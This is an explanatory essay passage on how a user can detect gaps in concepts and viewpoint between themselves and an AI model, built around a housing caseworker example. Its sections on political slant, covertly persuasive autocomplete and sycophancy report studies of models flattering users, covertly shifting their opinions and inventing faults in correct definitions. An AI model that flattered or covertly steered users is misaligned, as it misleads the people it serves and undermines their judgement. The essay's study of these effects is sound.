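The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, however, they misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples that the researchers showed them. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40 per cent of the time when asked to edit one so that it did or did not fit. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no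 questions to make guessing equal 1.)

When the researchers also required correct answers about several examples before crediting a model with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. The caseworker should therefore choose borderline files like those she has to decide, and not assume that success on them extends to other kinds of file.

Some models also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example of that concept. o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o about 32 per cent. A model that contradicts itself this often has no stable concept for a user to compare with their own.

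*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. This is a fair objection to the claim that no human would fail in these ways. (The critique also halves all three error rates, although the researchers had doubled only the first.) The objection matters less to the caseworker, who only needs to know whether the assistant's definition predicts its decisions. The definitions these models gave predicted their decisions imperfectly, and a human comparison group would not have changed that.

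Newer models have shown related weaknesses on different tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an item is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable items. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for judging on one set of tasks. For listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both models still had a large gap on tasks involving code. A user will therefore learn more by asking about particular cases than by asking for a complete list of what counts, because the list may omit items without any sign of it.

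Asking a model to approve a definition is not a reliable check either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a subtly wrong version of each. For example, the altered definition of a hyperparameter left out "of a neural network". The models were much better at spotting altered definitions than at accepting correct ones, the opposite of what Ejaz and colleagues expected. Most of the models rejected many correct definitions, sometimes inventing faults. Opus 4.6 was too lenient and often accepted definitions after noticing problems in them.

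Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since other professional glossaries define the same terms with different wording or emphasis. Even so, if the caseworker asked one of these models whether her definition of need was correct, its objections would be little help in predicting how it would rank the applicants.

### What "likely" means

One everyday test uses words for probability, which people and models can both turn into numbers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most models rank these words in much the same order as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, repeated the comparison with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 words or phrases expressed, and compared the answers with averages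 from 20 older studies of people.

The models again ranked the phrases in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people took it to mean almost no chance, and others about an even chance. Models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable", so a tenant who reads that eviction is "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the model would assign to the word. Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent, but their numbers still differed from people's.

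Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B, a small model, was off by 27 points on average, worse than the 25 it would have got by always answering 50.

These are tests of definition, and a model may use a word differently when it answers questions. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied use. They had models answer questions and include phrases such as "very likely", then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. The results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions differed greatly from what people mean by the same phrases:

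| Phrase | Human meaning | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

A reader who took "very likely" in its ordinary sense would have relied on those answers far too much. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's phrases about likelihood, read as people normally mean them, did worse than chance at predicting which of its answers were correct.

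The exact values warrant caution because they come from one older model and one set of questions, and the value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a small number of answers. Still, GPT-4o was also among the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, and as a group those models gave "very likely" a meaning close to the human one. As with the rhyme scheme, interpreting a word correctly did not guarantee using it that way.

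A user can avoid some of this by asking for a percentage, or by setting a scale in advance, such as "likely" for 60 to 80 per cent. To check whether the model follows the scale, the user has to collect answers marked "likely" and count how many turn out to be right.

When a model converts someone else's words into a number, its own beliefs may also affect the result. Petridis and colleagues report that in the 2024 study, models gave the same probability phrase a higher number when they believed the statement it was attached to, and that this effect was much larger than in people. If a surveyor's report calls a repair "likely" to fail, the percentage an assistant gives may partly reflect its own opinion of the repair.

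### Labels that stand in for something else

In a model built to make one kind of prediction, the concept gap may lie in the training data. Often nobody has recorded the outcome that users care about, so developers train the model on a recorded substitute, called a proxy label. Obermeyer and colleagues described a well-known example in 2019. American hospitals used a program to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much patients would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

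Suppose the housing office buys a model that predicts eviction, trained on court orders. Of every 100 households that lose their homes against their will, 60 leave after a court order and 40 leave before any order, because of a threatening letter. A model that predicted court orders perfectly would find only 60 of the 100. Its documentation could still truthfully report perfect accuracy, because the developer would have tested it against court orders too.

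The caseworker can look for this gap by asking exactly what the developer recorded as the outcome, who recorded it, and which households would be missing. She can also use the answers to find borderline cases, which here are tenants who left before their landlord went to court. She should check what risk the model would have predicted for these tenants. If it's low for most of them, she can still use the model to plan legal help for court hearings, but it's a poor guide to who will soon need a home.

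### Models whose concepts the user can correct

Some models, such as concept bottleneck models, are designed so that users can inspect the concepts behind a prediction. A concept bottleneck model gives each of several named concepts a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), then makes its prediction from those values alone. A model for identifying birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. If the user sees that the beak shape is wrong, they can change that value and the model will recalculate its answer.

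The design's developers showed that automatically replacing wrong concept values with the true ones made the final predictions more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested what happens when people make the corrections. In their first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model diagnosed 70 per cent of these images correctly. Participants could use sliders to adjust the values it displayed for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale".

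When the experts made no corrections to an image, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8 per cent of the time, nearly 12 points above its accuracy. When they did make corrections, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections helped the experts trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the experts chose when to make corrections, and may have made them mainly when they already doubted the model. Agreement above a model's accuracy also doesn't prove overreliance, because people and models can make the same mistake on a difficult image. The seven experts who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time and the other five 78.0 per cent, so there is no sign that corrections improved their diagnoses.

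In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models. One recommended the best move 98.9 per cent of the time and the other 81.3 per cent. Simply displaying the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, helped. With the better model, players chose the best move 91.0 per cent of the time when they saw the concepts and 84.6 per cent when they saw only the recommendation. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Across both models, the improvement was only just statistically significant.

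Letting players correct the concepts had less certain effects. Of the 52 players who could make corrections, 23 did. On the moves where they made corrections, they agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7 per cent of the time and with its last one 83.3 per cent. Following it more closely did not reliably improve their play. Among players who saw concepts and sliders but no other explanation, those who made corrections did better than the rest with the weaker model (84.3 against 75.7 per cent) and slightly worse with the better one (83.8 against 86.6). These differences could be due to chance. The researchers still warn that corrections may lead lay users to rely on a model too much. Someone who changes a correct value to a wrong one will get worse advice, and may follow it because it now reflects their own input.

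Both studies also found that people's corrections often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's final predictions more accurate. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Even when the concept values matched the features users saw in an image, the model's prediction could differ from what users thought those features implied. A caseworker might likewise raise "threat of eviction" from 0.1 to 0.9 and find that the applicant barely moved up the list, which would show her how little the model's measure of need depends on eviction.

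A general-purpose assistant can imitate this design if the caseworker asks it to score each applicant on named criteria before ranking them. But its ranking need not follow from those scores, and it may produce scores that fit a ranking it would have given anyway. The office could instead take only the scores and combine them in a spreadsheet with its own formula. Correcting a score would then always have a known effect on the ranking, and anyone who disagreed with the result could see whether the cause was a score or the formula.

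## Checking whether the model takes a different viewpoint

If the office and the assistant agree on every score but would combine the scores differently, the remaining difference is one of viewpoint. But before concluding that she and the assistant have different priorities, the caseworker should rule out a factual error. The assistant might put families first on the grounds that children who lose their home do worse at school for years. She can look for evidence on that claim, but no evidence will settle the matter if the assistant's reason is that society owes more to children than to adults.

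Many reasons mix factual claims with priorities. She can separate them by asking the assistant to assume that losing a home has no effect on schooling and to rank the applicants again. If the families drop down the list, the ranking depended on a factual claim she can check. If they stay at the top, the disagreement is probably about priorities.

Checking facts won't expose every viewpoint, because an answer can favour one side without containing a false sentence. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer on the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer recommended abolition because execution gives nobody a second chance. It did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and American readers judged it left-leaning.

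### Why there is no agreed zero point

People need a neutral point to measure how far an answer leans. In this invented example, 0 means families get no priority over single applicants and 10 means families always come first. The assistant's answer amounts to a 6.

| Possible neutral point | Position on the scale | How the assistant's answer looks |
|---|---|---|
| The current law | 8 | Too hard on families |
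| Average local opinion | 6 | Neutral |
| Halfway between the two main parties | 5 | Slightly too generous to families |
| The caseworker's own view | 2 | Much too generous to families |

Each of these is a reasonable place to start. Declining to take a side tends to leave the current law unchallenged, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Andrew Hall, a political economist whom Harrison interviewed, makes a similar point about models that adopt a neutral tone, calling neutrality "not a panacea".

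Perceived slant is the lean that readers report, and readers probably judge it partly from their own position, as in the last row. Measured slant is the distance from a standard researchers set in advance. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties as one such standard. Before the September 2026 election, they had six models write essays, blog posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals, and collected 148,302 responses. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The lean depended on the issue and the task, so a user would learn little from an overall political score about how a model handles housing.

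The result also depends on which model does the judging. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two AI graders on 250 prompts. They disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. One grader, GPT-5, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified only 19.2 per cent of far-left content and 2.0 per cent of far-right content, so asking a chatbot whether a text is biased is a poor check.

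Hall observes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration wants AI "free from ideological bias" but has not explained how to define or measure that.

### Readers who see a slant and writers who miss it

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer measured perceived political slant in AI models in 2025. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 political topics, comparing answers side by side without knowing which models had produced them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Readers perceived less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral.

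Agreement between the parties suggests that the perceived slant was more than a complaint from one side. But readers' ratings measure slant relative to an American idea of the middle. The models are also old now, so the ranking of companies is mainly of historical interest. Surprisingly, readers saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

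People who write with a biased assistant notice its bias much less. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment, in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The standardised effects were small, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

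Only 10 per cent of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it supported their own opinion, compared with 30 per cent when it contradicted their opinion. These figures are in effect hit rates for a mismatch that the experimenters built in. The study had no group with a balanced assistant, so it provides no false-alarm rate. It also sorted participants by the opinions they later remembered having beforehand, and the assistant may have slightly influenced those memories.

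*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. The second group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing and shifted less, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole effect.

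The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so rejecting every suggestion was evidently not enough to avoid the model's influence. These participants may have been harder to persuade than most, since Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the model.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards did not reduce the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change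 how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so ordinary autocomplete may have a weaker effect. They measured only the short-term shift and do not know what caused it. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the model's arguments fresh in mind.

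Differences between the participants' tasks may partly explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Westwood and colleagues. Westwood's participants saw two answers to the same question, so they could notice when one mentioned victims' families and the other didn't. They also knew that their job was to judge slant. Someone writing with a single assistant is trying to finish a sentence and sees one continuation at a time, with nothing to compare it with. Averaging many judgements can also reveal a lean that individuals miss. If readers called a model's answers left-leaning 53 per cent of the time and right-leaning 47 per cent, a single reader could hardly be sure of the lean, but several thousand judgements would make it clear. Neither team tested these explanations directly.

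### Absorbing a lean without noticing

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, distinguishes between spotting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. An expert may reject every comment an AI makes on a draft but still spend the afternoon on the issues it raised. Requarth cites an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did, although the agents mostly denied that the price had influenced them. He concedes that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

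People can also pick up a bias from an AI in tasks unrelated to politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed participants sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad. Working alone, participants had a small bias at first, which disappeared with practice. They then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.7 per cent of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed, and their judgements became more biased.

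Faces can be objectively happier or sadder on average, so this was not a difference in viewpoint. But the same process could affect priorities. The caseworker's early rankings would show whether her priorities had changed, just as opinions collected weeks in advance did for Williams-Ceci's participants.

### When the text no longer matches the writer

An assistant can also misrepresent a writer's opinion without changing what the writer thinks. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

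The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers' political opinions seem more extreme by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also made the writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points), better educated and richer. Writers rated the acceptability of AI making their politics seem more extreme at 35 on average, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Yet they edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

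About half of those who preferred the AI version said that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. Some of them may have been right, since people do not always manage to express a strong opinion strongly. The study measured distortion against the writer's own paragraph, so some of the differences it counted as distortion may not misrepresent the writer's opinion.

The researchers tried several remedies. They warned 669 new writers about the distortions, including the more extreme politics, but this did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect on political extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a model trained on readers' ratings to choose among several AI drafts reduced unwelcome distortions, but writers were less willing to accept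 the drafts it selected.

The amount of text the writer supplied made a larger difference. Across 20 scales, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's rating of the proposal, and 4.8 when it rewrote a complete paragraph. A caseworker who wants help with a policy memo should therefore draft it herself first, then compare the strength of each claim in her draft and the AI's version.

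### How flattery hides a gap

A model's tendency to agree with its user can completely hide a difference in viewpoint. If the caseworker writes, "I put the longest-waiting first. Is that fair?", the assistant may tell her that it is, and she would then think it shares her priorities. But when a colleague asks for a ranking the next day without stating a preference, the same assistant may put families first.

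Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published the main study of this effect in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models on general requests for advice and on online posts whose writers other people had judged to be in the wrong (Stanford University, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, 2026). The models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than humans did. More than 2,400 participants then took part in experiments with flattering and unflattering AIs. They trusted the flattering AIs more, but rated both kinds as objective at the same rate. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language.

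In an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to make amends. Some called the AI "fair" or praised its "honest assessment".

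However, the unflattering AI in that experiment was also one-sided. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as unjustified, and the flattering AI to treat them as justified. Participants thus failed to notice that the researchers had given both AIs a side in advance. The experiment does not show whether they could tell a flattering AI from a balanced one.

People seem to notice bias on political topics mainly when it goes against them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al.) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and certain, mostly because these chatbots presented one-sided facts.

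*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini both with no special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. On one set of questions, the default version agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time, and the version told to prioritise accuracy agreed 54.8 per cent of the time. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged correct answers to factual questions, the default version's accuracy was 59.6 per cent and the other's was 81.9 per cent. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with one version or another, they rated the more accurate version as less trustworthy than the default. A user who chose the version that felt more trustworthy would probably have chosen the less reliable one.

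### Agreeing with the verdict but not the reasons

Even when a model's recommendation matches the user's own choice without flattery, the two may have reached it from different values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates the two kinds of agreement. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued close relationships above achievement, the advisers responded like this:

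| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reason | Go to the party | It shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reason | Stay at home | Overextending yourself would harm the friendship | 40% |

The second adviser agrees with the participant here but would probably disagree if friendship and reputation conflicted. The participant can therefore better predict whether they will agree on the next case from the adviser's reason than from its recommendation.

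Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but not their preferred decision. They may have wanted a challenge based on values they accepted. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because it recommended the decision they actually preferred.

The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks and could also refuse all three. They refused in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because those questions used the same six situations. Participants with the strongest value preferences refused drafts 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent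 for those with the weakest. All the choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people do not consider shared values enough reason to delegate, and that the decision also depends on the stakes and on who is responsible.

### What developers publish about their models' stance

Users can learn what a model is supposed to do from its developer's statements. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and describes objectivity as the default, "with the user in control". Anthropic aims for even-handedness and has published bias assessments with each model since February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" test makes requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test also measures how well a model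 engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

These documents help most when a model plainly departs from them, for example by writing a persuasive letter for one party and refusing to write one for the other. They are less useful for the caseworker, because a test built around political disputes may not show how a model weighs having children against time on a waiting list. The statements also describe the developer's aims, and another company may add instructions that users never see, as Jakesch's team did to make GPT-3 argue for one side. If the housing office bought its assistant from a supplier, it should ask what instructions the supplier added.

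### Checks a user can run

Researchers have used some of the following checks to evaluate models, but there is little direct evidence that these checks help ordinary users notice when a model's viewpoint differs from their own.

The best-tested check on models is to reverse the opinion the user states. In one new conversation, the caseworker writes that she thinks families should come first and asks whether the assistant agrees. In another, she writes that she thinks the longest-waiting applicants should come first and asks the same question. She repeats each version a few times.

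| Families should come first | The longest-waiting should come first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | It is echoing her, so she still doesn't know its default |
| Agrees | Disagrees | It favours families |
| Disagrees | Agrees | It favours the longest-waiting |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | It favours another rule, or tends to contradict her |

If it agrees both times, she can ask for a ranking without giving an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of such echoing, in which a chatbot is likely to respond approvingly whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. Naveed and Fain gave models the same personal conflict from each person's perspective and counted how often the models sided with both. The caseworker could do this with a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. She shouldn't expect equal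 treatment on questions of fact, though, because if an assistant supported two different answers to a sum, at least one would be wrong.

She can also ask for the strongest case against the assistant's answer, which may reveal what it left out, such as an argument for the longest-waiting applicants. The nearest evidence is from Westwood and colleagues, who found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. They did not test whether an opposing case helps people spot a slant. A model may also argue the other side badly, but someone who holds that view can judge whether it has.

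The caseworker can also ask for the reasons before the verdict. The assistant lists the considerations and how much each should count, and she marks the ones she accepts before seeing an order. This may keep her from examining the reasoning less carefully once she likes the result. The study of the three advisers presented decisions and reasons together, so it did not test whether the sequence matters. Once she has seen the order, she should change a fact that one of the reasons mentions and see whether the order changes, as in the test with borderline files.

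Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that a full draft reduces distortion, but it might not prevent the user's opinion from shifting later.

Finally, she can put the same question to several models. This is promising because people in Westwood and colleagues' study perceived slant when they saw answers side by side. But agreement among models is weak evidence of neutrality. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions on Swedish issues, while ChatGPT more often gave neutral or ambivalent text and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. If four assistants all put families first, the caseworker would learn more from a colleague who favours people who have waited longest than from a fifth assistant.

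## Choosing whether to accept, check, correct or override

A user who suspects a gap can accept the model's answer, check it against other evidence, correct the model's information or instructions and run it again, or override it. The choice depends on how likely the user and the model each are to be right. If the user has already formed an answer, whether it matches the model's is evidence about both probabilities.

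### What agreement and disagreement are worth

In the earlier example, the user is right 70 per cent of the time. The model is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar cases, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 50 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose again that each question has two possible answers and that, within each kind of case, the user's errors are unrelated to the model's.

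When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. On familiar cases, only the model is right 0.90 × 0.30 = 27 per cent of the time, and only the user is right 0.10 × 0.70 = 7 per cent of the time. They therefore disagree on 34 per cent of familiar cases, and the model is right in 27 ÷ 34 = 79 per cent of those disagreements. The same steps give the other figures:

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
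|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model is right | 27% | 15% | 24% |
| Only the user is right | 7% | 35% | 14% |
| Both are right | 63% | 35% | 56% |
| Both are wrong | 3% | 15% | 6% |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 95% | 70% | 90% |

A user who knows only that they and the model disagree should follow the model, which is right 63 per cent of the time. A user who recognises the case as unfamiliar should keep their own answer. Disagreement alone is a weak sign of an unfamiliar case, since it raises the chance of one only from 25 to 33 per cent.

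When the user and the model agree, that is evidence their answer is right on familiar cases, but not on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar cases the model is only guessing, so the shared answer is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as the user alone. Agreement would be stronger evidence if there were more than two possible answers, because unrelated mistakes would rarely match.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the same thing misleads both the user and the model. Suppose that the user and the model are still right on 70 and 80 per cent of cases respectively, but are wrong together on 15 per cent instead of 6, perhaps because both read landlords' statements that contain mistakes. They now agree on 80 per cent of cases and are right in 81 per cent of those. The model alone is right 80 per cent of the time, so the user's agreement adds almost nothing. The user will probably feel more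 confident, though, because the two agree more often than before. Disagreement now favours the model more strongly, since the model is right in three out of four cases where they disagree.

### When a check is worth its cost

Following whichever side is more accurate still leaves some errors, and the caseworker may be able to catch them by ringing a landlord or asking a colleague. A check is worth making if

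chance of error × loss from an error × share of errors the check would catch > cost of the check

Suppose that she and the assistant each decide whether a household belongs on this week's list for emergency interviews. A mistake takes 180 minutes of staff time to put right. A call to the landlord takes 15 minutes and would reveal 80 per cent of mistakes. With the accuracies in the worked example, a call saves this much time on average:

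| Situation | Answer she would use without a call | Chance that it is wrong | Time saved by a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, familiar case | The shared answer | 5% | 7 minutes |
| Disagreement, familiar case | The assistant's | 21% | 30 minutes |
| Agreement, unfamiliar case | The shared answer | 30% | 43 minutes |
| Disagreement, unfamiliar case | Her own | 30% | 43 minutes |

The call is worth 15 minutes in every situation except the first. If she could not tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, a call after an agreement would save about 14 minutes on average, slightly less than the 15 it takes. She would then skip the call whenever they agreed, even on the unfamiliar cases where it would have helped most. If a family could lose its home because of a mistake, the harm would be far greater and she should always call.

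The check has to use separate evidence. Rereading the landlord's statement would not reveal its mistakes, and asking the same model again would miss any error it makes consistently.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related rule for people who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. Solving it is worthwhile only if

user's accuracy − AI's accuracy > cost of the effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

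If working out the answer herself takes the caseworker 18 minutes, and a right answer is worth 180 minutes more than a wrong one, the work is worthwhile only if she is more than ten percentage points more accurate than the assistant. A rational user will therefore sometimes accept an answer they could have improved. This is reasonable if the same person does the work and bears the loss from errors. But here the caseworker does the work and the applicant bears most of the loss, so an office that rewards her only for speed gives her a reason to check too little.

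The researchers tested whether payment could change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for any image they solved themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for any image they solved themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image 51 per cent of the time, the second 13 per cent and the third 20 per cent. Many people in the second group collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. On images where people usually outperform the AI, accuracy was 50 per cent in the first group, 48 in the second and 57 in the third. The targeted bonus looks promising, but the gain was a quarter of a standard deviation. With groups of 60 people, a difference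 of that size would not normally be statistically significant, although the paper reports it as highly significant. People in the third group also completed fewer images.

### A response for each gap

If the caseworker can trace a disagreement to a particular gap, she can do better than follow the overall odds.

When the assistant lacks a fact that she has, the usual remedy is to supply it and ask again. If the system or the office's privacy rules do not allow that, she may have to override the answer, but only if the fact would change the outcome, as a letter threatening eviction probably would. A data gap can also be a reason to trust the assistant more. If it has read five years of correspondence that she has only skimmed, the disagreement may come from something she missed, so she should ask for the relevant passage before overriding the answer.

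For a concept gap, she should settle the meaning and rerun all the files. Overriding single answers is a poor remedy because the assistant will apply the wrong meaning to the next file too. If she moves one tenant up the list by hand, others facing eviction whose files she hasn't read will stay near the bottom. She should trust the assistant more if its concept is the one the task requires. For example, if the allocation rules define overcrowding by the number of people per room and she has been judging by how cramped a flat looks, she should switch to the rules' definition.

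The odds calculated above do not apply to a viewpoint gap, because there is no right answer. She can keep the facts the assistant has gathered and apply the office's priorities herself. If none have been set, she can ask the housing authority to decide. In the study of three advisers described earlier, people were more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them.

An assistant whose priorities differ from the user's can still give a useful second opinion. Its recommendation is most informative when it goes against the assistant's usual preference. If an assistant that normally puts families first recommends a single man, his case is strong even by a standard that disfavors him.

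When a user cannot tell whether the model differs from her in data, concepts or viewpoint, she can add the missing fact, then the definition, then the priority, keeping each correction even if the ranking has not yet changed. These responses follow from how the gaps arise, but there is little direct evidence on how well they work for ordinary users.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

The user in the worked example needs to know that they are right 70 per cent of the time. If they thought they were right 90 per cent of the time, a disagreement on a familiar case would look like a toss-up, although the model is right in 79 per cent of such disagreements. If they thought they were right 50 per cent of the time, a disagreement on an unfamiliar case would look like a toss-up, and they might give up an answer that is right 70 per cent of the time.

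The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied how it affects reliance on AI. The 249 participants answered six logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time, and could change their answers. They then guessed how many of the six they had got right.

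| Guess about own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. Underreliance could also lead to overestimation, because they sorted people by their scores on the same six questions. Someone who rejected good advice got a lower score, and was therefore more likely to have overestimated it. Bad luck on a few questions would have the same effect.

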